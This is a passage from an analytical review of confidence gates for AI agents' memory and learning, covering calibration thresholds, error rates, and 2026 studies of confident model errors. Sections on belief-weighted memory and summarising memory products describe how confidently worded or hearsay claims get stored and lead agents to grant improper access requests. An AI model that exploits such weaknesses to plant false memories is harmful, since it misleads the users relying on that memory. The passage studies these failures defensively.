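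The calibration set contained equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions from ARC-Challenge. In the test set, half the questions were hard, a third were medium and the rest were easy. The error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 11% and 9% when the mix didn't change. This is the effect of a lower $a$ shown in the earlier table. The change in mix was mild, but the average error rate for Qwen3-4B was 9.9%, just under the limit.

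Even without a change in the mix, the failure rate is 9 to 11%, above the promised 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, which they say makes the bound loose, but a loose bound should produce fewer failures. A more likely cause is that the procedure tries 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tried. Chance variation in the test set probably adds to the count.

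The difficulty groups came from the model's own confidence scores, so the grouping itself might have caused the failure. When Salem and colleagues graded difficulty with a different model's scores, the limit still failed in 31 to 39% of trials for all three models they tested.

Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty group mostly solved the problem. With the independent grading, the error rate exceeded the limit in 2% of trials for Qwen and Llama and 7% for Gemma-3-4B. Salem and colleagues also built a stricter version whose guarantee holds for all groups at once, but it reduced coverage from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. Group thresholds protect against a change in the mix of groups only if the system can tell which group a candidate belongs to, and they don't protect against a kind of question that was missing from the calibration set.

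Changing the prompt raised the error rate more than the new mix did. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, the error rate among accepted answers was 20.3%, twice the limit. Setting a new threshold on answers to the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. The questions and the model's weights did not change. This is consistent with Althoubi's finding that a reasoning mode can change how token probability relates to correctness.

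A threshold can also become too strict when the questions change. One set on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, admitted 28.8% of Llama's answers on ARC-Challenge, compared with about 70% for a threshold set on ARC-Challenge. It admitted none of the other two models' answers. An operator therefore can't assume that an old threshold will be too strict or that it will be too loose.

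### The labels a learning system needs

A system that learns causes such changes itself. Each update to the weights can alter both the answers and the confidence scores, so a threshold chosen before the update may no longer suit the model. Once the system has stored the easy facts, the remaining claims are also more likely to be hard, which lowers $a$ even if the model is no worse than before.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six models to predict which questions they could answer. They sampled five answers to each question, labelled the question as within or beyond the model's ability, and trained the model on those labels. Supervised training damaged the ability that the labels described. On average, the models kept 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. A model could therefore learn its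 labels well and still make wrong predictions about which questions it could answer after training. Reinforcement learning on the same labels left performance almost unchanged, but finding this out required sampling and checking new answers from every trained model.

Some calibration data remains usable after the model is updated. If the operator has a set of claims already known to be true or false, the new model can easily score them again, and the operator can use those scores to reset the threshold. The system must never train on those claims, or its scores for them will no longer be evidence about its scores for others. For candidates that the model generates itself, the operator needs questions with known answers, so that software can check the new model's answers. Neither kind of set covers subjects that have only just begun to appear in the system's input.

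Setting a threshold for a new subject requires new labelled questions. Salem and colleagues measured how many by moving Llama from MMLU-Pro to ARC-Challenge and setting the threshold using only labelled ARC questions.

| Labelled questions | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 68.2% | 70.4% |

Twenty-five labels were too few to certify the 10% limit, even with no errors among them. A few hundred were enough to recover nearly all the coverage. Labeling that many is manageable for a product that changes twice a year, but Cursor's coding model can change every five hours. If each version also brought new kinds of candidates, certifying a 5% error rate would take at least 59 newly checked acceptances per version, or about 280 a day. Certifying a 1% rate would take about 1,400 a day.

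Mistakes in the calibration labels can also make the threshold too strict or too loose. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, coverage for Qwen3-4B fell from 85% to 8.5%. Most answers were correct, so most flips marked a correct answer as wrong, which made the threshold stricter. A language model acting as judge may instead mark false claims as true if it makes the same factual errors as the model it is checking, and the threshold will then be too loose.

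Online methods avoid separate rounds of calibration by adjusting the threshold continually. In a simple version, somebody checks admitted claims as they arrive, and after the $j$-th check the threshold moves to

$$\tau_{j+1} = \tau_j + \eta\,(E_j - \alpha)$$

where $E_j$ is 1 if the claim was false and 0 if it was true, $\alpha$ is the error limit and $\eta$ is the step size. An error raises the threshold by a large step, and a true claim lowers it by a small one. After $N$ checks with $k$ errors, the threshold has moved by $\eta(k - \alpha N)$. On a scale from 0 to 1 it can't rise more than one step above 1, because the gate then admits nothing and there is nothing left to check. It follows that

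$$\frac{k}{N} \le \alpha + \frac{1-\tau_1+\eta}{\eta N}$$

With a starting threshold of 0.9 and a step size of 0.01, the error rate over the first 1,000 checked claims can exceed the limit by at most 1.1 percentage points. This bound holds no matter how the model or the questions change, because the derivation assumes nothing about either.

This method needs a constant supply of labels. The error limit applies directly only to the claims that somebody checks, so these must be a random sample of all admitted claims to represent the rest. The limit is also a long-run average, so when the questions suddenly get harder, the gate admits extra errors until enough checks have failed to raise the threshold. The unchecked errors remain in memory or in the weights afterwards.

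## How often models are wrong at high confidence

Few studies report both the error pass rate (the share of false claims that are admitted) and the admitted error rate (the share of admitted claims that are false), but many publish enough counts to calculate them. All the evidence below comes from models answering test questions or making similar judgements. None of the models stored or trained on their answers.

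### Agreement on financial questions

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 financial questions. Three quarters were multiple-choice, taken from professional exams, and the rest required a calculation from financial tables. The researchers altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, and made three variants for each kind of change. They used the agreement between the answers to the original and to its three variants as the confidence score.

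| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Agreement below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 |

With a threshold of 0.8, a gate would have admitted 1,213 of the 2,014 errors, an error pass rate of 60%. About 5.8% of the admitted answers were wrong, compared with 8.7% of all answers. The gate would also have kept 93% of the right answers, which makes it very similar to the imaginary gate in the previous section that admitted 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. (The counts look more precise than they are, because the same 800 questions appear many times.)

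Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 reduced confident errors only from 7.2% to 5.05% of all answers. The share of errors that passed the threshold fell from about 83% to 58%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of these errors are stable false answers with confidence far above any cutoff.

Part of the explanation is simpler, and lies in the score:

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log n}$$

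Here $H$ is the entropy of the $n$ answers, and $n$ is 4. The score is 1 if all four answers match and 0.59 if three match, with no possible value in between. Every threshold from 0.6 to 1 therefore admits the same multiple-choice answers.

The same property explains why 77.7% of the confident errors (942) were identical across all variants. Exactly 942 confident errors were on multiple-choice questions, where a score above 0.8 requires identical answers.

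Four matching answers are also weak evidence that a model will always give the same answer. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time has a 41% chance of giving it four times in a row. More variants would catch some of these errors, but not those the model repeats every time.

The error pass rate was 48% on the easier of two exams for financial analysts, 58% on the harder one, 60% on a market analysis exam and 83% on the calculations. The 83% rate is surprising because agreement worked well on open-ended mathematics in Althoubi's tests. A plausible reason is that a model that takes a number from the wrong row of a table will repeat the mistake however the question is worded.

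### Errors that models share

Asking a second model helps less than it would if models made errors independently. On 4,264 items that both models answered, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 159 confident errors in common, 3.5 times the 45 that Zhang and colleagues expected if the errors were independent.

Differences in difficulty could produce a factor of this size on their own. Suppose each model is confidently wrong on 1% of easy questions and 21% of hard ones, and a fifth of the questions are hard. Each model then has an overall rate of 5%, so independence predicts shared errors on 0.25% of questions. The actual share is

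$$0.8\times 0.01^2 + 0.2\times 0.21^2 \approx 0.89\%$$

which is 3.6 times as high, even though neither model's answer influences the other's on any given question. Models also learn from much of the same text, so they may pick up the same misconceptions.

The published factor may be too low. An expected count of 45 shared confident errors would require each model to be confidently wrong on about 10% of the items, twice the rate reported for the whole study. At the reported 5%, we would expect only about a dozen if the models' errors were independent. The figure of 45 looks more like the expected number of shared errors of any kind, compared with the 282 that occurred.

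At a rate of 5%, each model would have made slightly over 200 confident errors on the common items, and requiring the second model to agree would have caught roughly a quarter of them. Zhang and colleagues' claim that combining models does not detect these errors is therefore too strong.

Ding found signs of the same overlap between GPT-4.1 and a Claude model on 46 graduate-level science questions, but the models shared only 12 errors and the result was not statistically significant. On one question, every model chose D but the answer key listed B. The key may be wrong, which would make this shared confident error a correct answer.

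### Stated confidence in six laboratories' models

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) audited one leading model from each of six laboratories. Each model answered each of 41 questions three times by searching a collection of invented financial documents, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. One condition included only the documents needed for the answers, and the other added many irrelevant ones.

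The published counts by confidence band are enough to calculate both error rates. The table shows how a gate with a threshold of 90 would have handled the full collection. Wrong answers given without a confidence score count as rejected.

| Model | Wrong overall | Coverage | Error pass rate | Admitted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 21% | 96% | 22 of 26 (85%) | 19% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 26% | 82% | 22 of 32 (69%) | 22% |
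| Gemini-3.1-Pro (Google) | 33% | 84% | 21 of 40 (53%) | 20% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 22% | 66% | 9 of 27 (33%) | 11% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 20% | 69% | 7 of 24 (29%) | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 26% | 62% | 5 of 32 (16%) | 7% |

GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. When it had only the relevant documents, all 123 of its answers were in the top band, so a gate with this threshold would have admitted all of them. Fable 5 was close to calibrated when given only the relevant documents. Its average confidence in the top band was 94.5%, and its accuracy was 94.8%. With the full collection, its accuracy in that band fell to 88.9%, but its average confidence fell only to 93.5%.

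Confidence still said a good deal about accuracy. Across all six models, with the full collection, these were the results by band:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 564 | 85% |
| 80–89 | 95 | 64% |
| 60–79 | 39 | 41% |
| below 60 | 25 | 4% |

The irrelevant documents made all six models state confidence of 90 or more less often, but the error rate among those answers still rose for every model. For Fable 5, the share of answers at 90 or more fell from 79% to 66%, while their error rate rose from 5% to 11%.

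These error rates are probably too high, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers over their formatting. For example, it did not always recognise "$8.4M" as $8.4 million. Sánchez reports that 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80, but that a provisional re-marking reduced this to about 50%. Two of the 41 questions were also defective. With so few questions, the smaller differences between models could be due to chance.

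Re-marking also reduced the overlap between the models' failures. Of the questions that at least one of the six models failed, 47% were failed by four or more under the original marks, compared with 14% after re-marking. Faulty marking creates confident, shared errors because several good models will all be sure of a right answer that the grader rejects.

Models can be overconfident even on tasks that are marked mechanically. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs that software can check exactly. They found widespread miscalibration, mostly overconfidence, and concluded that a simple confidence threshold would be unreliable.

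### Mostly false claims despite a low error pass rate

A confidence gate can reject most false claims and still let through more false claims than true ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open math problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model gave a probability of success for each problem and then tried to solve them all. The researchers excluded 13 problems that had already been solved or were stated incorrectly.

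The model solved nine of the remaining 87 problems, all with computer-checked proofs. Its success rate was 0.103, but its average stated probability was 0.617, which implied about 54 solutions. The probabilities still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%).

If the candidate belief is "I can solve this problem" and the threshold is 0.75, the gate admits 13 of the 78 false claims. This error pass rate of 17% is far lower than the 60% on financial questions. But the gate admits only 17 claims in total, so the admitted error rate is 76%.

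This gate is the more selective of the two, admitting true claims at 2.7 times the rate of false ones, compared with 1.5 times for the financial gate. But its result is much worse because 90% of the candidates were false. A system working at the edge of its ability will often have mostly false candidates.

The sample of successes is small, and not all of them are independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. The probabilities were also forecasts made before the model attempted a proof. Confidence in a finished proof might be more accurate, but the study did not measure it.

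### Models that judge claims

A gate can also use a separate model to judge a candidate. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 9,852 items. The judges had to detect five kinds of error, including false facts, claims not supported by the source document, and contradictions within a text. One judge was OpenAI's general model gpt-6-sol. The other five were decision models, which return a verdict and its probability without writing any text.

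The general model assigned a confidence of at least 0.9 to 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its errors. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore have reduced the error rate by only about a fifth, though these two figures aren't enough to calculate the resulting rate.

For the decision model gpt-6-luna, 47% of errors passed the 0.9 confidence threshold, and 23% of the verdicts that passed were wrong. For the other four decision models, between 10% and 30% of errors passed. The rate was lowest for clef, which reached 0.9 on only a quarter of its decisions.

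The dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in how overconfident decision models were, and the choice of model for 15%. When gpt-6-luna judged whether answers were faithful to their source, it was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95. The graduation-date gate makes the same kind of check, so an operator would need to test the judge on the system's own material.

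### Certain errors about known facts

Some confident errors occur on questions that the model can apparently answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model consistently answered correctly over six attempts. They then added a short introduction before each question, such as a message from somebody who needs help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model answered wrongly.

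The study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the next most probable one, and semantic entropy. Each measure used the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a balanced sample. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the confident side of the threshold. This is an error pass rate, but only for errors about facts the model knew. An admitted error rate would also have to include questions the model couldn't answer.

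Post-training made these errors more confident. About 20% of them had a token probability of at least 0.5 with the base version of Mistral 7B, and about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9 with the post-trained version. Simhi and colleagues also compared two different introductions and found that the same questions produced confident errors with both far more often than chance would predict.

*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), used 56 more natural prompts and found that 9% to 43% of such errors were confident. To test whether the models really had the knowledge, it shifted their internal activity towards the pattern of truthful answers. This corrected up to 22% of the errors about facts the models seemed to know but less than 8% of the errors about facts they did not, which suggests that there is a real distinction between the two kinds of error.

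Both studies used small models, with 7 to 27 billion weights, so their percentages may not hold for current leading models. Size alone did not help within this range, since the largest model was about as confident in its errors as a model a third its size.

These errors may be easier to catch than misconceptions, because the experiment was designed so that the model answered correctly when asked the question plainly. A gate could therefore ask the question again without the conversation in which the claim arose, and hold back the claim if the answer changed. Neither study tested this, and it would not catch a false belief that the model repeats in every setting.

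### The choice to answer

Models also make a confidence decision of their own when they choose between answering a question and admitting that they don't know. A current measure of this is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall from an independent benchmarking company. Its hallucination rate is

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

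The published figure approximates the error pass rate of a gate that stores every answer the model chooses to give. Wrong answers are the false candidates that pass, and declined questions stand in for the false candidates that are rejected. The model would have answered some of the declined questions correctly, so the denominator is too large and the true error pass rate is somewhat higher.

The lowest rates on the board are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, has a rate of about 69%. It answers 68% of questions correctly and has a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 46, so it answers about 22% incorrectly, out of the 32% that it doesn't get right.

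The same arithmetic works for Gemini 4 Carbon, whose net score is 54. If $c$ is the share it answers correctly, then $c - 0.11(1-c) = 0.54$, so $c$ is about 0.585. For every 1,000 questions, the two models compare roughly as follows:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 680 | 585 |
| Wrong | 220 | 45 |
| Declined or partly right | 100 | 370 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
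| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 24% | 7% |

If Carbon would have got a fifth of its 370 other questions right, its true error pass rate would be about 13% instead of 11%. The correction is small compared with the gap between the developers.

A memory filled with Fable's answers would hold 95 more true claims than one filled with Carbon's, but also 175 more false ones. The larger memory is better only if a false claim does at most about half as much harm as a true one does good, which will rarely be the case in a system that stores claims for later use.

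This comparison doesn't measure the confidence that either model would assign to its answers. A model may answer readily and still assign a doubtful answer low confidence, which a gate could use. Two other studies suggest that recent Claude models do this.

### Models whose high confidence was accurate

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text and state their confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 0.4%. Both tended to understate their confidence. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon were 3.1% and 3.3%, which reverses the developers' order on the recall test.

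These figures are shares of all answers, so neither of the gate's two rates can be calculated from them alone. About 95% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's answers were wrong, and its confident errors were 5.1% of all its answers, so its error pass rate at 80% was about 5%. But it was right on only 5% of texts, so about half or more of its confident answers must have been wrong.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) also reports shares of all answers, but with much less favourable results. ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 gave a wrong answer with a self-rating of at least 9 out of 10 in 6.7% of legal cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and Meta AI in 31.7%.

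Some models are at least as well calibrated as a person. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. It ranked them by average Brier score, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question.

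Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 69% of the questions right. Newer models were not always better, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones from the same generation.

The Brier score limits how often a model can be wrong at high confidence, although it doesn't give either of the gate's error rates. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 or more adds at least 0.81 to the total squared error, so with a Brier score of 0.103, such answers can make up at most 0.103/0.81, or 12.7%, of all answers. Claude Opus 4.6 got 24% of the questions wrong, so at most 53% of its errors could have passed a threshold of 0.9. The real figure is probably much lower, since the model was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

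The best results at a threshold of 0.9 come from *EarthRecord* (2026), in which models used satellite images to answer questions about changes in land.

| Model | Runs with confidence of 0.9 or more | Right in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.8% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 41.3% | 96.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.6% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 84.9% |

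The last column gives the admitted error rate, which is zero for the two Claude models, 2.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. The error pass rate is also zero for the Claude models. For GPT-6.1 Sol it can only be estimated. The model's accuracy of about 92% on the two main groups of questions suggests that roughly one error in six passed.

GPT-6.1 Sol comes closest to what an operator would want, because it kept more than half of its answers with few errors. Opus 5.5 had a perfect record, but on very few runs, and a gate set at 0.9 would have discarded nearly all of its correct answers. Even when its confidence was below 0.7, Opus 5.5 was right 79% of the time.

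## Confidence gates on an agent's memory

The error rates in the previous section come from models that answered questions and stored nothing. In a few 2026 experiments, researchers put a gate in front of an agent's memory and counted the false entries that got in. The rate of false entries ranged from about 1% to 99%, and much of the difference seems to come from what the gate compared each claim with.

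### ConsistencyGate and planted errors

ConsistencyGate is the gate that checked Alice's graduation date. A model first splits the incoming text into single-sentence facts, and the software stores each fact whose five support ratings average at least 0.7. Zhang and Li tested the gate on three sets of candidate facts. Half the facts in each set are true and half are false. The first set has 2,000 synthetic facts about five short invented texts, such as a recipe and a library record. The second has 50 pairs of facts from ten conversations of 400 to 700 turns, and the third has 41 pairs from 20 shorter conversations. In the conversation sets, a model made each false fact by changing one detail of a true one. For example, it changed "Sweden" to "Germany" in a fact about which country somebody had moved from.

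With Qwen2.5-32B, only 1.2% of the stored facts were false on the synthetic text, but 34.1% were false on the long conversations and 36.7% on the short ones. If every fact had been stored, 50% would have been false.

These are admitted error rates. The error pass rate follows from them because each set has equal numbers of true and false candidates. If the gate admits a share $t$ of the true candidates and $e$ of the false ones, the share of stored facts that are true is $P = t/(t+e)$, so

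$$e = t\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

The gate admitted 58% of true facts from the long conversations, which gives $e = 0.58 \times 0.341/0.659 \approx 0.30$. It admitted 93% from the short conversations, which gives $e = 0.93 \times 0.367/0.633 \approx 0.54$. The same calculation works for the other models.

| Model | False entries, synthetic | False entries, long | True facts rejected, long | Error pass rate, long | False entries, short | True facts rejected, short | Error pass rate, short |
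|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.2% | 34.1% | 42% | 30% | 36.7% | 7% | 54% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 18.9% | 40% | 14% | 26.9% | 7% | 34% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.0% | 29.7% | 48% | 22% | 40.0% | 5% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2% | 19.0% | 32% | 16% | 32.1% | 7% | 44% |

The comparison between models isn't quite fair, because Gemma and Scout used a threshold that rises from 0.4 to 0.8 as the memory fills. With a fixed threshold of 0.7, Scout's false entries on the synthetic text fell from 14.0% to 0.3%.

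The synthetic test was easy. As a last resort, the procedure for creating false facts added "which is incorrect" to a true one. Zhang and Li treat the 1.2% as a best case. On the conversations, Qwen admitted true candidates at less than twice the rate of false ones, not much better than the agreement gate did on financial questions.

Repeating the question helped little. With the rising threshold, going from one rating to ten reduced Qwen's false entries on the synthetic text only from 6.9% to 5.6%, presumably because a model that misreads the evidence once will usually do so again. Raising a fixed threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced them much more, from 6.9% to 1.2%. A faster version of the gate reads the probability of "yes" from a single model run. With Qwen, it admitted no false facts from the synthetic text, but 40.0% of its entries from the long conversations were false.

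### The price in true facts

In real use, usually fewer than half of the candidate facts are false. In the pipeline at Meta that Owolabi and colleagues examined, about 8% of assertions lacked adequate support. Suppose 80 of 1,000 candidates are false and Qwen's rates on the long conversations apply. The gate then stores 534 true facts and 24 false ones, which lowers the error rate among stored facts from 8% to 4.3%. But it discards 386 true facts to block 56 false ones, which is worthwhile only if storing a false fact does at least about seven times as much harm as storing a true one does good. With the rates from the short conversations, this break-even ratio is below two.

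Losing true facts may matter less than it appears from these numbers. On unaltered long conversations, Qwen scored 0.271 at answering questions from memory without the gate and 0.267 with it. Many of the discarded facts were therefore probably redundant or irrelevant to the questions. Scout's score fell more, from 0.239 without the gate to 0.202 with it.

The pass rates for the conversations are rough. Zhang and Li also tested a random gate that admits each extracted fact with a probability of 60%, yet it reportedly passed 90% of true facts in the long conversations and 83% in the short ones. This would make sense if they counted messages instead of facts, since a message that yields two facts has an 84% chance of getting at least one past the gate.

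Some of the "false" entries may also have been true. One altered message gave the wrong date for a dance class, but the fact extracted from it was only that two people had attended a class together. The test counted this as an error because the original message was false.

### What the gate used as evidence

On the synthetic text, the gate compared each candidate with the passage it came from. In the conversation tests, the agent first processed the whole conversation, and the researchers then put the correct versions of the test facts directly into its memory. When a true or altered message arrived, the gate searched that memory for supporting evidence. These tests therefore measured whether the gate could detect a conflict with a memory that already contained the right answer.

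This makes the 42% rejection rate more worrying. The gate rejected true facts that were already in the memory, apparently because the search often failed to find a clear statement of them. For example, the gate rated the true statement that a man named Calvin had gone to a car show with his father 0. An agent that checked new facts only against its memory would find it even harder to recognize true ones, since its memory contains no support for a fact it encounters for the first time.

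### A store that the agent writes for itself

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a memory that consists almost entirely of the agent's own answers. The model is asked for a figure about an invented company, which it can't know from training. The memory starts with ten records, and either one or nine of them give a false figure that differs from the true one by a single digit. At each of 150 steps, the software draws eight records at random, asks the model for the figure, and adds the answer to the memory, and it never deletes any records.

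Without a gate, the store usually ended up near one of two extremes. In 220 runs with five models, all starting from nine false records, 173 ended with mostly false records and 39 with at most 31% false. Early answers could determine the outcome. In two runs, Gemma 3 27B was given seven false records and one true one. In the first it answered with the true figure, and the store ended up 7% false. In the second it repeated the false figure, and the store ended up 99% false. Newer and larger models could also end up with mostly false records, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in all 20 of its runs.

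Chen and colleagues then added a gate that admits an answer only if it matches the majority of the eight retrieved records. Apart from the ten starting records, the gate compares answers only with the agent's own earlier output. On new runs with three models, the average share of false records was 73%, 75% and 93% without the gate, and 99.4% for all three with it.

This result follows almost entirely from the rule. If the store has one true record, at least seven of any eight retrieved records are false, so the gate rejects every true answer. After $W$ admitted answers, the false share is

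$$f = \frac{9+W}{10+W}$$

which is 99.4% if all 150 answers get in. The model can no longer affect the outcome except by giving answers that the gate rejects. Without the gate, a model that sometimes picked out the one true record could gradually repair the store, but the gate blocks exactly those corrections.

The gate would also block corrections that come from the model's own knowledge. In an ungated version of the experiment with real countries and capitals, every retrieved record named the wrong capital in some cases. In those cases, models repeated the error 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best.

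The same rule works well when the store starts with one false record. The majority is then always true, so the gate can't admit a false answer, and 150 admitted answers would reduce the false record's share of the store to 0.6%. In the experiment, the gate helped or made no difference for all five models when the store started this way.

### Does checking a source explain the difference?

ConsistencyGate checks a source, while the majority gate checks the agent's own earlier output. The tests only partly support this difference as an explanation for the conflicting results.

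| Test | Evidence the gate used | State of the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConsistencyGate, synthetic text | the source passage | correct | about 1% of false candidates pass |
| ConsistencyGate, conversations | the agent's memory | researchers had added the true facts | 30% and 54% pass |
| Majority gate | the agent's memory | 1 of 10 starting records false | helps or makes no difference |
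| Majority gate | the agent's memory | 9 of 10 starting records false | no true answer passes |

The last two rows use the same gate and the same kind of self-written store, but the gate helps in one case and does harm in the other. A gate that checks earlier output is therefore not always harmful, and its effect depends on whether the evidence is mostly right. A source can be wrong too, as when Alice misremembers her own graduation year.

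The agent's own output is still more dangerous evidence than a source passage, because it changes with every write. A false entry in the store makes the next false answer more likely to match the majority, while the agent's mistakes don't change the source passage.

The two studies also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the evidence. Chen and colleagues treat ConsistencyGate as a gate that relies on majority agreement, but it averages ratings of support rather than taking a vote among records. They also say their result is for the simplest possible gate and may not carry over to richer ones. Still, ConsistencyGate might well fail in the same store. In the conversation tests, it rated statements that contradicted its memory 0, and it would presumably rate a true figure 0 too if seven of eight records contradicted it. A direct test would give the same rating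 gate the same candidates, once with the source passage and once with a store with a growing share of false records.

Adding verified records from outside the store helped, especially early on. Chen and colleagues replaced 15 of the 150 answers with the true figure. The store became mostly false in 20% of runs when these records came first, 40% when they came last, and 47% without them. Each condition had only 15 runs, but adding true records early also worked best in larger experiments with more of them.

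### How a rumour becomes a confident fact

A gate that checks for support can still fail if the software has already rewritten the evidence. Many memory products summarise conversations into short factual statements, and *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found that these summaries drop expressions of doubt. In one test, a user casually mentioned that a colleague had been promoted to administrator. Two products, mem0 and LangMem, turned every version of this remark into a plain statement that the colleague was an administrator, while a store that kept the original wording never did. Changing the model that wrote the summaries made little difference, as all four models removed the doubt from at least four of five remarks.

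This can happen without any attempt to deceive. Kwon also wrote conversations in which an employee really had been an administrator but later lost that status. If the conversation included the change, both products updated their memory, and an agent that controlled access granted none of the 16 improper requests. If the change happened elsewhere, both products kept the old status as current, and the agent granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

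The agent responded to how confidently the memory was worded and mostly ignored where it came from. With a flat statement that the employee was an administrator, all five models granted 81% of requests, and a false reference to an official record gave the same result. When the memory said "probably", two Claude models granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. "Reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models. (A stronger model, GPT-5.4, discounted hearsay almost completely.)

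A gate that compares the summary with the original remark may catch the change, since a casual mention only partly supports a flat statement. A later gate that sees only the stored summary can't detect it. The summary fully supports the claim, so the gate gives it a high score even though the only evidence is one casual remark. Kwon told the summarising model to preserve doubt, which lowered wrong grants on hearsay from 45% to 10% without weakening statements that were confident to begin with. Giving the agent a reliable staff directory to check reduced wrong grants to zero in the three models tested.

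### Confidence as a weight

Instead of admitting or rejecting each claim, a memory can store a probability for every possible value and give more weight to claims that look reliable. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a system that estimates reliability $r$ from a claim's wording. With two possible values, each new claim changes the odds of the value it names as follows:

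$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{r}{1-r}$$

Confident statements had an average reliability of 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. Suppose the memory starts with 2012 and 2015 equally likely as the year Alice graduated. A confident mention of 2012 raises its probability to 95%, and a hedged mention of 2015 then raises the probability of 2012 further, to about 98%. Any claim with a reliability below one half therefore counts as evidence that the claim is false, which is odd for a hedged statement such as "I think it was 2015".

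Singh tested the system on 60 short scenarios with conflicting statements. In four of the five kinds of scenario, the true statements were the more confident ones, and the system identified the current value every time. A memory that always kept the newest value was right 67% of the time, and a language model that read all the statements was right 90% of the time. In the fifth kind, the false statements were the more confident ones, and the system was wrong every time, while the memory that kept the newest value was right 42% of the time.

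Anyone who can write a confident sentence can therefore get a false claim into such a memory. False claims that Singh worded to sound authoritative received an average reliability score of 0.96. A rumour could receive a similar score if it is summarised before its reliability is estimated.

Singh's remedy is to limit reliability by how much the system trusts the source:

$$r = \min(\text{trust in source},\ \text{confidence of wording})$$

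With the source's trust set at 0.2, even 50 repetitions of a false claim could not overturn four trusted statements. This is unsurprising, because at 0.2 every repetition makes the claim less probable. The protection failed when trust rose above about 0.55, or when the false claim arrived through a tool that the system trusted. The protection also suppressed true corrections from low-trust sources, which reduced accuracy on the conflict scenarios from 100% to 54% on average.

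### Confidence in using a memory

The best results for confidence come from a system that uses it to decide when to rely on a memory. In *A Control Architecture for Training-Free Memory Use*, Lu, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, a collection of mathematical rules and worked examples. The model first answers without them. If the average log-probability of the answer's tokens is below a threshold, the software retrieves some entries and the model answers again. The second answer replaces the first only if its confidence is higher by a set margin and it passes format checks.

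| Arithmetic problems | No memory | Second attempt without memory | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 74.0% | 74.0% | 81.0% |
| ASDiv | 77.5% | 77.5% | 85.2% |
| MultiArith | 87.8% | 88.0% | 89.1% |

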